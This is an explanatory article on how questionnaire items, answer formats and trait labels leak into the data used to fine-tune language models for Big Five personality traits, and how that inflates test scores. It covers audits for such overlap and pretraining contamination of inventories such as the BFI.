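# Inventory leakage and teaching to the test in evaluating personality fine-tuning

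## What does a higher questionnaire score show about a fine-tuned model?

Trait fine-tuning is further training of a language model to raise or lower a personality trait in the text it produces. A developer might want a more agreeable customer-service agent, or a set of simulated people who differ in temperament. Most of this work uses the Big Five, a standard division of personality into openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To check whether the training worked, researchers commonly give the model a personality questionnaire written for people, once before training and once after, and compare the scores.

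Many questionnaires are public, so their statements, or very similar ones, can end up in the training text. The score may then rise because the model learned how to answer those statements, even if little else in its writing changes.

### Inventories and how they are scored

An inventory is a standard personality questionnaire scored by trait. It consists of short statements, called items, such as "I am the life of the party", which the respondent rates, usually from 1 to 5. Research on language models often uses two inventories, the Big Five Inventory (BFI), which has 44 items, and the IPIP-NEO, which has 300-item and 120-item versions. The IPIP-NEO is named after the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public collection of 3,320 items from which psychologists assemble scales.

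Agreeing with a forward-keyed item raises the trait score, while agreeing with a reverse-keyed item lowers it. Under the IPIP scoring rule, answers to forward-keyed items earn from 1 point for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". Reverse-keyed items are scored in the opposite direction, so an answer of 4 earns 2 points. The scale score is the sum of the points, but many papers divide it by the number of items and report a mean between 1 and 5.

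The Mini-IPIP6, a short questionnaire in the IPIP collection, measures extraversion with four items, two keyed each way. Here are invented answers from a model before and after an imagined fine-tuning for extraversion:

| Item | Keying | Answer before | Points | Answer after | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party. | forward | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Talk to a lot of different people at parties. | forward | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
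| Don't talk a lot. | reverse | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Keep in the background. | reverse | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | | | 10 | | 18 |
| Mean | | | 2.5 | | 4.5 |

Two very different training sets could produce the large rise from 2.5 to 4.5. One might hold thousands of conversations with a sociable speaker. The other might hold only the four statements above, each followed by the digit in the "after" column. The total is 18 either way. Even partial overlap with the questionnaire can raise the score substantially. If training fixed only the two forward-keyed answers at 5 and left the others unchanged, the total would be 15 and the mean 3.75. Mixed keying catches a model that agrees with everything, because four answers of 5 give 12 points, the midpoint, but it doesn't catch a model that has learned the right answer to each item.

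A person's answers to a personality questionnaire are reports about their life. In one 50-item IPIP questionnaire, people are instructed to describe themselves as they are now, compared with others of their own sex and roughly their own age. A language model has no such peers and doesn't go to the parties that some items mention, so its answer to an item matters only for what it predicts about the model's other output.

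The score also depends on how researchers collect the answers. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) presented each item separately and took the most probable option on the rating scale as the model's answer. The score then depends entirely on the probabilities of a few digits or letters, so training that changes only those probabilities is enough to change it. *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2022) instead let the model continue each statement in free text and used a second model to classify the result, so training a model to favor certain digits or letters should affect the score less.

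### What fine-tuning changes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the replies it should give, adjusting the model's weights to make each word of those replies more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, used SFT to train GPT-3 on demonstrations that people had written.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed a loss that compares the model with a frozen reference copy. The loss depends only on the margin, which is how much more the model favors the preferred reply over the rejected one than the reference copy does, and it falls as the margin grows. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model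 Alignment* (2024) points out that both replies can become less probable while the margin grows.

Both methods change the probabilities of pieces of text, and neither adjusts extraversion directly. If a model trained on conversations then answers "Keep in the background" differently, the change is a finding because it shows that some effect of the training carried over to the item. If the item was in the training text, the new answer is just what the model was trained to produce.

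A published example shows how much interpretation can go into a single questionnaire score. For *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built 100,000 short dialogues, 20,000 per trait, half showing a high level of the trait and half a low one. The style came from a generator trained on Facebook posts by people with known trait scores, and the situations came from an existing set of social dialogues. For DPO, the rejected reply was the one showing the opposite level of the trait. The smaller of their two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored 3.0 for extraversion on the BFI without any training or personality prompt, 4.7 after SFT for high extraversion and 4.8 after DPO. Li and colleagues took results like these to mean that the traits were "effectively embedded".

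The training data here are a strength because they come from posts and dialogues, not from a questionnaire. The comparison with the 3.0 baseline is less convincing, because at test time the trained models also received an instruction naming the trait and its level, and the baseline did not. The untrained model scored 4.8 when told to show high extraversion, so the BFI scores provide no evidence that training added anything to the instruction for high extraversion. Training did add something for low agreeableness, where the score was 2.4 with the instruction alone, 1.2 after SFT and 1.0 after DPO. The baseline was also exactly 3.0 on four of the five traits, with no spread over five runs, which looks more like a habit of choosing the middle option than an average personality.

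### Three claims behind one score

A higher score can support claims of very different strength, and papers do not always specify which claim they are making.

The weakest claim a higher score can support is that the model now answers these items differently. To support it, a researcher needs to use the same items, prompt and sampling settings before and after fine-tuning, with enough repetitions to show that the difference exceeds the noise. Varying the wording around the items also helps, because models are sensitive to it; Serapio-García and colleagues ran each test under 1,250 combinations of instructions and short biographies. Leakage doesn't undermine this claim, because a model that has memorised its answers still answers differently. Steady answers don't prove that the model has the intended personality. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality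 Induction* that fine-tuning on essays made questionnaire answers 15 to 33% less variable, but no model matched more than 3 of 32 target profiles.

A stronger claim is that the model answers any question about the trait differently. Testing this requires questions that were not used in training, worded differently and preferably in another answer format. It also requires questions about other traits, whose answers should stay roughly the same, because if every score rises, the model has not become more extraverted in particular. Psychologists call these two requirements convergent and discriminant validity. Serapio-García and colleagues tested the first by correlating each IPIP-NEO trait score with the matching BFI score. For the second, they required the matching correlation to exceed the correlations with non-matching traits by at least 0.40 on average. Their models had not been through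 trait fine-tuning. For a model that has, agreement between the two inventories would not support the stronger claim if the fine-tuning set contained items from both.

Most people who hear that a model "is extraverted" will understand the strongest claim, that it has a disposition that shows in varied tasks. Evidence for this claim has to come from situations in which nobody asks the model to rate itself, such as conversations, drafted messages or choices between courses of action. Serapio-García and colleagues warn that a model's reliable answers on an agreeableness questionnaire may not reflect how agreeably it behaves elsewhere. Their test of criterion validity, the degree to which a score relates to outside outcomes, used 11 further psychometric tests, so it still relied largely on questionnaires. Their separate experiment, in which models wrote social media posts, is closer to the kind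 of evidence required.

None of these claims follows from another. A model could chat like an extravert and still pick 3 on every item. Fine-tuning could also make a model answer every extraversion item ever written with perfect consistency without changing how it chats.

### Leakage and teaching to the test

Inventory leakage occurs when training data contains an inventory's items, paraphrases of them, its answer format or its scoring key. A researcher with access to the data can look for it without running the model. Teaching to the test is training that raises the score on a test without a matching change in what the test is meant to measure. The phrase comes from schools, where a class drilled on last year's exam questions may do well on the exam without learning much more about the subject. Finding out whether this has happened requires further measurement of the trained model.

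Li and colleagues observe that researchers who prompt models into a personality often take their descriptions from the same questionnaires they later use for testing, and warn that this may bias the assessment. Caron and Srivastava (2022), in *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, had already roughly measured this problem for items in the prompt rather than in training. They placed an answered item, such as "I am always the life of the party", before each of the ten extraversion items of a 50-item inventory, and did the same for the other traits. One of the ten items repeated the one in the prompt, so a model could copy its answer. The correlation between the expected and observed shifts in scores was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2, two early language models. When they replaced the answer to the repeated item with the model's original answer, the correlations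 fell to 0.25 and 0.40. They caution that the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the drop is what one would expect from copying, and most of the effect remained.

Leakage does not always lead to teaching to the test. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) deliberately trained on questionnaires. They built a small network that turns a target profile into a soft prompt, a string of learned vectors placed before the model's input. They trained it partly on ordinary dialogue and partly on items from the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120, with answers computed backwards from the scoring key. For example, a target of 4 out of 5 on extraversion yields the answer 4 on a forward-keyed item and 2 on a reverse-keyed one. The training data therefore contained the items, the answer format and the key. Yet when they retrained the system without the questionnaire data, its dialogue got worse.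 AI judges asked which of two conversing agents was higher on a trait were correct 75.3% of the time with the full system and 51.3% without the questionnaire training, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is one experiment on one 8-billion-parameter model. Another method, PsychAdapter, reached 77.0% on the same model and dialogue data with no questionnaire training, so questionnaire answers are hardly necessary for trait expression. They may have compensated for a weakness in the method that used them. Still, the result shows that finding inventory items in a training set doesn't mean the trait is absent, even though the inventory can no longer serve as independent evidence of it.

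Pretraining contamination is related to leakage but distinct from it. It occurs when the web text used in pretraining includes an inventory's items and their scoring keys, so the model has learned about the inventory before any trait fine-tuning. This contamination is present in both the "before" and "after" measurements, so it need not raise the score by itself, though it may make a rise easier to produce.

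In ordinary overfitting, a model does better on its training examples than on fresh examples of the same kind. The usual check, testing the model on examples set aside from training, can miss leakage. If the training set mixes dialogues with questionnaire answers, a random portion set aside will contain questionnaire answers too, and the model will do well on them. Splitting a single inventory has a similar limit. A model trained on half of the items may answer the other half as intended, which usually counts as good generalisation, and still have learned only how to fill in questionnaires.

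### Items as a sample

The four statements in the table matter only as indicators of extraversion, and psychologists chose them from a much larger set of possible indicators. Another IPIP scale for the same trait includes "Make friends easily" and, reverse-keyed, "Speak softly". One could write hundreds more items, and extraverts also do things that no questionnaire mentions. A short scale is useful because the answers to a few items predict the answers to the rest.

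In people, answers to some questionnaire items predict answers to other items on the same trait fairly well. The Mini-IPIP is a 20-item questionnaire with four items per trait. According to the IPIP site, its four extraversion items correlate at .78 with the six items of the longer scale that it leaves out, and correlations with the full scale are higher only because the two scales share four items. The prediction works because the person's extraversion influences all ten answers and nobody has coached the person on four of them.

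Coaching breaks that link. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's answers on all extraversion items by 0.3 points in the extraverted direction, and training on the four items in the table shifts those by a further 1.7. The mean of the four items rises by 2.0 points, as in the table, while the mean of any other extraversion items rises by 0.3. A researcher who sees only the four items will conclude that the model changed more than six times as much as it did across the trait. The 1.7-point difference is the leakage gap, which is the score change on items like those trained on minus the change on a held-out instrument. A held-out instrument is a measure whose items, and close paraphrases of them, did not appear in the training data.

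This arithmetic simplifies real cases. Some items respond to a trait more strongly than others, so a small gap can arise without any leakage. Training on one statement probably also changes answers to similar ones, which would make the gap misleadingly small. The correlation of .78 describes people, and a language model's answers may not correlate in the same way. Serapio-García and colleagues found stronger evidence that scores were reliable and valid in larger and instruction-tuned models than in others. For a small or lightly trained model, then, answers to four items may be poor predictors of answers to the rest, even without leakage.

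## How does questionnaire content get into the training data?

The coached model's training data in the last example contained four items word for word. Leakage is often less direct, and sometimes the training text contains no sentence from the questionnaire.

### Items and paraphrases

In the simplest case, a training example pairs an item with a target answer, such as "Love large parties" followed by "Very Accurate". These examples are easy to make because the items of the International Personality Item Pool are in the public domain, so anyone may copy, edit or translate them.

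Zhu, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, trained a model on questionnaire items to answer as a particular person did. Their dataset, Personality Alignment with Personality Inventories (PAPI), holds answers from more than 300,000 people. For DPO, they used the person's answer as the preferred reply and its opposite as the rejected one. If the person chose "Very Accurate", the rejected reply was "Very Inaccurate". They also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that gives the model a reward for each answer it tries. The reward was the negative of the distance, on the five-point scale, between the model's answer and the person's. The test score was the average of that distance, so PPO trained directly on the quantity the test measured.

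This is a reasonable design for predicting how someone will answer a questionnaire. It becomes a problem if the test repeats the trained items, or if a reader takes a good result as evidence of a broader disposition.

Some items also appear in more than one inventory. "Talk to a lot of different people at parties", one of the four Mini-IPIP6 items in the earlier table, is in the IPIP-NEO too. A researcher who trains on one of these inventories and tests on the other needs to check the item lists for overlap.

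Paraphrases of questionnaire items can arise without copying. The BFI has respondents rate whether they are "talkative", and the Mini-IPIP6 includes the item "Don't talk a lot". Training a model to disagree with the second item is very close to training it to agree with the first.

Questionnaire items can also enter the training data through text written by a language model. For one of their comparison methods, Zhu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct turn a person's 120 answers into a short description. The input included "Make friends easily: Moderately Accurate", and the output described someone "making friends easily and loving large parties". The answer to "Worry about things" was neutral, but the model wrote "You tend to worry about things", keeping the item's wording while changing its answer. The researchers used the description as a prompt, but fine-tuning on the same text would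 put the items into the training data.

### Dialogues generated from items and facets

Psychologists divide each Big Five trait into narrower parts called facets. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) lists six for extraversion: warmth, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity, excitement seeking and positive emotions. A developer who wants extraverted dialogues might give a generator a facet description or a questionnaire item. Given the item "Love large parties", the generator might write a scene that shares no important words with it, in which a friend asks about the weekend and the speaker has invited forty people and hopes they will all bring someone.

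The same paper introduced TRAIT, a personality test made of multiple-choice questions about detailed scenarios. According to the *Dataset Card for TRAIT Benchmark*, its developers expanded 71 questionnaire items into a set 112 times as large. That number matches the BFI's 44 items plus the 27 in a questionnaire on darker traits. TRAIT is a test, not a training set, but it shows how many questions can be generated from a few items. A model trained on TRAIT and then tested on the BFI would already have been trained on about a hundred variations of each BFI item.

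Zhu and colleagues used a template for testing that could just as easily produce training text. It prompts a model to invent a situation in which a given item is relevant and to describe its actions, thoughts and emotions in that situation. For the item "Would never cheat on my taxes", the model wrote a first-person account of someone who is short of money, considers altering some figures and then files an honest return.

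Training on text like this differs from training on answers, because someone who invites forty people is behaving like an extravert, and a model that learns to write such scenes has learned part of the trait. But if every dialogue is based on one of the 44 BFI items, the training concentrates on the situations that the BFI asks about, and the BFI score will probably overstate the change in other situations. This risk is lower for the BIG5-CHAT dialogues because their situations came from an existing set of social dialogues.

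### The answer format and the trait label

A training set can contain no personality items and still teach a model how to fill in a questionnaire. The PAPI prompt gives a statement about "you" and five options, lettered A to E, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". A model trained on thousands of harmless preferences in this format, such as "You prefer tea to coffee" with the answer "Very Accurate", may learn to choose a definite answer instead of the middle option. If it previously tended to answer 3, the midpoint, as the untrained model in BIG5-CHAT seemed to, this could change its scores a lot. The direction of the change might depend on what the model had learned about questionnaires in pretraining.

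The DPO data in PAPI was slanted in this way. Zhu and colleagues left out every "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate" answer because it has no opposite to serve as the rejected reply. A model trained on the remaining answers could easily underuse the middle option when it imitates people who choose it often.

Refusals can also affect the scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model in the same study, refused about 20% of the questions, and the researchers excluded those cases. If training on the format makes a model answer items it used to refuse, its scores before and after training cover different items, and that alone may cause some of the change.

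Using the same trait label in training and testing causes a different problem. For another comparison method, Zhu and colleagues used the prompt template "You are an AI with [trait] level [score]". If "You are an AI with extraversion level 5" precedes every sociable reply in the training set, and the test places the same line before "Love large parties", the model can learn which answers go with that line and behave exactly as before when the line is absent. A high score then shows that the model responds to the label. The trained models in BIG5-CHAT also received an instruction naming the trait at test time. Running the test with and without the label would show how much of the score depends on it.

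### PAPI and the nested IPIP inventories

PAPI illustrates a less visible route, in which one inventory contains another. The IPIP-NEO-300 and the IPIP-NEO-120 cover the same 30 facets, six for each trait. The long version has ten items per facet, and the short version uses four of those ten.

In an earlier version of the PAPI paper, Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024) called the 300-item inventory "a superset" of the 120-item one. They trained on people's answers to the short version and tested on the same people's answers to the long one, the IPIP-NEO-300. Their formula for the test score defines the test data as the IPIP-NEO-300 answers. Taken literally, this means 120 of the 300 test items (40%) were also training items. If each person answered the shared items only once, the training and test answers to those items are identical.

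The researchers set aside 300 people as a test set, using cluster analysis to choose people who represented the range of personalities. This doesn't remove the overlap, because they adapted a model to each test person's 120 answers and then measured how far the model's answers to the long inventory were from that person's. The error runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 4.

In the 2025 version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR, Zhu and colleagues excluded the 120 shared items from a secondary test in which the model writes about each statement. They describe no such exclusion for the main multiple-choice score, so it is unclear whether the main results include those items. The public release, WestlakeNLP's *PAPI-300K*, doesn't resolve this because it has a single split, labelled "train", whose 307,000 rows appear to correspond to people rather than items. For the Dark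 Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), the researchers did separate the items, using 18 for training and 9 for testing.

It matters because an average over all 300 items mixes recall with prediction. Here are invented errors for two methods:

| Method | Error on 120 shared items | Error on 180 other items | Average over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, recalls most trained answers | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
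| B, recalls none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The average for method A is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.80. Method A therefore appears to beat method B by 0.2 points, although it is 0.2 points worse on every item that wasn't in its training data.

Something like this may have happened in PAPI. Zhu and colleagues propose a method called Personality Activation Search (PAS), which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It finds the attention heads (small components of the network) whose activity best separates "Yes" from "No" answers to the person's training statements, then shifts their output in a fixed direction. The most successful setting used 24 heads. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average error across the five traits is 0.88 for PAS, 0.98 for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights (reported in an appendix), 1.49 for DPO and 1.52 for PPO.

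In the worst case, PAS reproduced all 120 shared answers perfectly and its error on the other 180 items was 0.88 / 0.6, or about 1.47, which is no better than a moderately skilled guesser's. This is unlikely, because a fixed shift in 24 heads has little capacity to store 120 separate answers. DPO and PPO change the weights and could memorise answers more easily, yet they did much worse, so overlap probably doesn't explain PAS's lead over them.

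The comparison with GPT-4o is harder to interpret. GPT-4o received the IPIP-NEO-120 material in its prompt, so it could have copied 40% of the answers if the shared items were in the test. Its average error was also 0.88. On the Dark Triad, where copying was impossible, its error was 0.80, which suggests that its accuracy didn't depend on copying. The error of PAS rose to 1.49 on the Dark Triad, but the rise can't be attributed to the missing overlap, because Dark Triad items differ from Big Five items in many ways and PAS had only 18 of them to learn from.

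The secondary test, which doesn't use the shared items, gives some independent support to PAS. GPT-4o scored how well each text matched the person's answer to the statement. PAS's text scored higher than DPO's in 33% of comparisons, lower in 23% and the same in 44%. This advantage is much smaller than the gap between 0.88 and 1.49 might suggest.

### Why removing the shared items is not enough

Even if the researchers had dropped the 120 items from the main score, the remaining 180 would still come from the same 30 facets, and some would nearly paraphrase trained items. In the gregariousness facet, the short inventory includes "Avoid crowds" and "Prefer to be alone". The six items found only in the long inventory include "Don't like crowded events" and "Want to be left alone". A model trained on someone's answer to "Avoid crowds" could answer "Don't like crowded events" with little other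 information about their personality.

To extend the invented example, suppose that 60 of the 180 remaining items are near-paraphrases, and that method A's error is 0.6 on those and still 1.2 on the other 120. Its average error over the 180 items is then 1.0. This average is less misleading than one that includes the shared items, but it still understates the error of 1.2 on the items that are not near-paraphrases.

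Splitting by facet is stricter. For extraversion, a researcher could train on the warmth, gregariousness and assertiveness items and test on activity, excitement seeking and positive emotions. Near-copies would be much rarer, and the model would have to infer cheerfulness, for example, from a liking for company. Errors should be higher on this test even without leakage, because people who enjoy parties are not always cheerful. A sensible comparison is how well people's own answers on three of the facets predict their answers on the other three. The answer format would still be the same in training and testing.

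### Choosing a model by its test score

The inventory can influence the final model without being in the training text. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If they keep the checkpoint with the highest BFI extraversion score and report that score, they have used the BFI both to choose the model and to evaluate it.

Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true extraversion score of 3.8, and chance moves each measured score by a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest measured score will be about 4.17 on average, so selection alone adds 0.37 points. The gain is smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. But selection can also favour a checkpoint with a real quirk, such as answering "Love large parties" with a 5 while being no more sociable than the others in conversation.

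The same applies to any setting that researchers tune. PAS has a strength setting between 0 and 10, and Zhu and colleagues search for the value that gives the lowest mean error. They don't say whether they measured that error on the person's training answers, which would be harmless, or on the test answers, which would make the reported error too low. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing checkpoints and settings on one instrument and reporting the result on another.

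### Auditing the overlap

To check for leakage through text, a researcher can compare the training set with the test items directly. The simplest method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. It is fast and finds exact copies, but it works poorly on items as short as those in personality tests. "Talk to a lot of different people at parties" has nine words, so a filter that looks for 13-word runs can never match it on its own. "Trust others" has two, and a two-word filter will flag a lot of unrelated text. The instructions around the items can also cause false matches, because if every example contains the same question template, every example matches. It makes sense to strip the template first and search for whole items instead of fixed-length runs.

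An n-gram filter won't match "Avoid crowds" with "Don't like crowded events", whatever the value of n. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that rephrased or translated questions from tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming got past such filters. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on rephrased questions reached scores comparable to GPT-4's. Unlike those tests, a personality inventory has no correct answers, but the filters miss its reworded items for the same reason. Yang and colleagues also found similar overlap with test questions in synthetic training data, so personality dialogues generated with a language model may contain reworded inventory items.

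Embeddings can find many of these paraphrases. An embedding model turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor computes the similarity between each training sentence and each questionnaire item, then inspects the closest pairs. Before doing this, the auditor needs to split long dialogues into single utterances, because one item-like line has little effect on the embedding of a whole dialogue.

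This method is known to handle opposites poorly. "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" concern the same subject, so a general embedding model may place them close together. *Comparing Human Expertise and Large Language Models Embeddings in Content Validity Assessment* (Milano, Ponticorvo and Marocco, 2025) describes how Hommel and Arslan addressed this in their embedding model for survey items. They changed the training data to give contradictory sentences signed similarities, which separates introversion from extraversion. An auditor wants to find opposites, because training the answer to one item largely fixes the answer to its opposite. But an unsigned similarity won't show whether training raised or lowered the score on the test item.

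A cut-off is also hard to choose, because all extraversion items resemble each other to some degree and no particular similarity score separates items about the same trait from items that make the same statement. How well embeddings work also depends on the kind of text. Milano and colleagues asked ten psychology graduate students to rate how well items fit the Big Five traits, and compared them with embedding models. The models did better than the students on the short descriptions in the BFI, but worse on the Big Five Questionnaire, whose items describe behavior in more detail. The study tested matching items to traits rather than finding duplicates, but it suggests that embeddings will be less reliable for dialogues, where the item has become a scene about forty guests.

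A human or model judge can handle such cases by deciding whether someone who agrees with the item would also have to agree, or disagree, with the training text. Judges will differ, so it helps to use several and report their agreement. Milano and colleagues used the content validity ratio, (n − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the number of judges and n is the number who consider an item essential to its trait. An auditor could instead count the judges who consider two statements equivalent. If eight out of ten do, the ratio is (8 − 5) / 5 = 0.6.

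Comparing 100,000 dialogues with the 44 BFI items means judging 4.4 million pairs, which takes a lot of compute. For benchmarks, Yang and colleagues proposed using embeddings to pick out the closest candidates and a strong language model to judge only those. Any pair the embeddings miss is therefore never judged. To estimate how much overlap the audit misses, a researcher could hide 50 known paraphrases and item-based dialogues in a copy of the training set and count how many the audit finds. If it finds 40, a result of "no overlap" deserves only moderate confidence.

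Readers need the full training and test prompts to find a shared answer format or a trait label in the test prompt. They also need an account of how the researchers selected the final model to tell whether they chose a checkpoint by its test score. Comparing training statements with questionnaire items will not reveal any of these problems.

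## How well do models know the questionnaires before fine-tuning?

A model may already have learned an inventory from academic papers and online repositories. An audit of the fine-tuning data can't detect this pretraining contamination because it covers only the last stage of training.

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models know psychometric questionnaires and concluded that popular inventories such as the BFI show strong contamination. Their evidence is convincing for GPT-5 and a few other models, but most of the high scores come from tasks that a model could do by understanding the items, without having seen the questionnaire. This matters for test design because rewording an item can stop a model from relying on memorized wording, but not from understanding what the item asks.

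### Five tests of prior knowledge

Han and colleagues used the BFI-44 and three other questionnaires. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) covers values such as security and achievement, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) covers moral concerns such as fairness and loyalty, and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3) covers the three Dark Triad traits.

In the recall test, a model received the name of an inventory and an item number, and had to give the item's exact wording. Refusals were excluded, and each remaining reply was scored by how similar its embedding was to that of the real item, with identical texts scoring 1. In the masked-keyword test, the model saw an item with its most informative word hidden, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and was scored on how often it supplied exactly that word.

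The remaining tests concern scoring. For trait matching, the model had to assign each item to one of the traits the inventory measures. This test is graded with an F1 score, which penalises both wrong assignments and missed items and reaches 1 only if the model makes no mistakes. For option scoring, the model received an item, its trait and the answer options, and had to state how many points each option earns. For target scores, it had to choose the option that earns a requested number of points (the lowest, middle or highest possible). The last two tests are scored by average distance from the correct number of points, so lower is better.

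| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall by item number (similarity) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Masked keyword (success rate) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.16 to 0.41, depending on the inventory |
| Trait matching (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.2 with five traits |
| Option scoring (error) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 on a 5-point scale, 1.94 on a 6-point scale |
| Target score (error) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 on a 5-point scale, 2.17 on a 6-point scale |

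The baseline for the three scoring tests is random guessing, and the baseline for recall is the similarity between an item and a short definition of its trait. The keyword baseline is weaker because Han and colleagues had no model they knew to be uncontaminated. They used the 10th percentile of the 21 models, roughly the third-lowest score. They call this choice heuristic and warn that even low-scoring models may have seen the items. If all 21 models had memorised half of an inventory, the baseline would be high and no model would score far above it.

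### Which results show memorisation

Correct recall by item number would be the hardest result to explain without memorisation, because nothing in "BFI, item 6" suggests that the item is about being reserved. On this test, the average model's similarity score was only slightly above the baseline, a generic definition of the trait, on the BFI (0.36 against 0.32) and the SD-3 (0.24 against 0.19). It was below the baseline on the PVQ-40 (0.37 against 0.41) and the MFQ (0.17 against 0.30).

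A score at the baseline could still reflect some knowledge, because the baseline always uses the correct trait's definition. The first five BFI items cover extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, and items 6 and 7 return to extraversion and agreeableness. A model that had learned this order could write a plausible item for the right trait without having memorized the real one. A useful extra baseline would be the similarity between each item and a randomly chosen item from the same inventory.

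The averages also hide large differences between models. Here are the BFI results for six of them, including ratings from a second model, which judged how close each recalled item was to the original on a scale from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar):

| Model | Recall similarity | Judge's rating | Recall requests refused | Keywords recovered | Option-scoring error | Target-score error |
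|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 5.74 | 14% | 84% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.58 | 3.07 | 2% | 57% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 4.63 | 71% | 67% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.57 | 3.32 | 0% | 32% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.28 | 1.59 | 15% | 21% | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.20 | 1.00 | 98% | 23% | 2.25 | 0.53 |

GPT-5 has clearly memorised most of the BFI. It recovered 84% of the hidden keywords, and when it attempted to recall an item by number, the judge usually rated the result as nearly the same as the original. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has probably memorised much of the inventory too, although its recall figures cover only the 29% of requests it didn't refuse. GPT-5 mini and GLM-4.5 show partial recall. For most of the other models, the judge's average rating was below 2.

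Refusals make some of the other figures close to meaningless. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a recall similarity of 0.95 on the MFQ, the highest in the study, but it refused 96.9% of the requests, which leaves three replies across 32 items and three runs. Han and colleagues report less contamination in the Llama models, but Llama 3.1 405B also answered only about three of its 132 BFI recall requests, so its low similarity is very weak evidence of how much it memorized.

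There is separate evidence that this model can retain text that it doesn't produce on request. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce long passages of copyrighted books, that the instruction-tuned version hardly did so, and that fine-tuning on novels by Haruki Murakami restored most of the recall. Books are much longer than questionnaires, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a model may know a questionnaire it refuses to recite.

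The masked-keyword test avoids most refusals and shows more widespread memorisation. Many adjectives would fit "I see myself as someone who is ___", so a model that regularly supplies the right one has probably seen the item. GPT-5 recovered 88% of the keywords on the PVQ-40, 81% on the MFQ and 61% on the SD-3. Its recall by number on the MFQ was 0.31, almost exactly the baseline, so it seems to have memorised the sentences but not their numbers. Weak recall by number therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't memorised an inventory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused nearly all recall requests, recovered 73% of the keywords on the BFI and 82% on the PVQ-40.

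Some keywords are easier to guess than others, though. PVQ-40 items are short portraits of a person, and the rest of the portrait may make the missing word easy to guess. This could explain why the average success rate was 57% on the PVQ-40 and only 31 to 35% on the other inventories. Han and colleagues suggest that the BFI and the PVQ-40 are more contaminated because they are more widely available, but the PVQ-40 also has the highest baselines on both item tests, and average recall on it was below the baseline. More generally, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites cases in which language models completed texts word for word that they had never seen in that exact form. One could control for guessing by writing new statements in the style of each inventory, masking a word in each, and subtracting the success rate on these from the rate on the real items.

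### What a model can do by reading the item

Trait matching produced the most impressive average, an F1 of 0.94, but is the weakest evidence of contamination. The model is given the five traits and has to pick the one that "Is talkative" measures. Anyone who knows what "extraversion" means can do this without having heard of the BFI. The embedding models that Milano and colleagues tested also matched items to traits from their meaning. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (2024) describes earlier work in which embedding models predicted how people's answers to different survey items correlate, which doesn't require memory of a scoring key either.

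Models can score the response options without knowing the technical scoring keys, because the prompt names the trait and instructs them to reverse the scores if the item requires it. To score "Is reserved" for extraversion, a model only needs to associate being reserved with lower extraversion.

The results for the Qwen models support this explanation. Qwen3-14B recovered only 21% of the BFI keywords, and its recall was below the baseline, yet it made no errors in scoring the options. Qwen3-235B recovered 14% of the keywords, the second-lowest rate in the study, and hit every target score. Both models apparently remembered little of the items but could still work out how the answers were scored. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remembered far more, missed the target by an average of 0.46 points. Across all 21 models, the correlation between keyword success and target-score error on the BFI is about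 −0.33. A negative correlation would be expected if memory helped, but with only 21 models this one is too weak to distinguish from chance.

Llama 3.1 405B had an option-scoring error of 2.25 on the BFI, which is worse than random guessing. Scoring every item backwards would give an error of 2.4, so the model may have reversed the scale on almost every item rather than failed to understand the items.

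Han and colleagues say that models can strategically adjust their answers to reach a desired score. Their prompt stated the target and asked for the matching option, so the experiment shows that models can do this when asked, but not that they do it when simply given the questionnaire.

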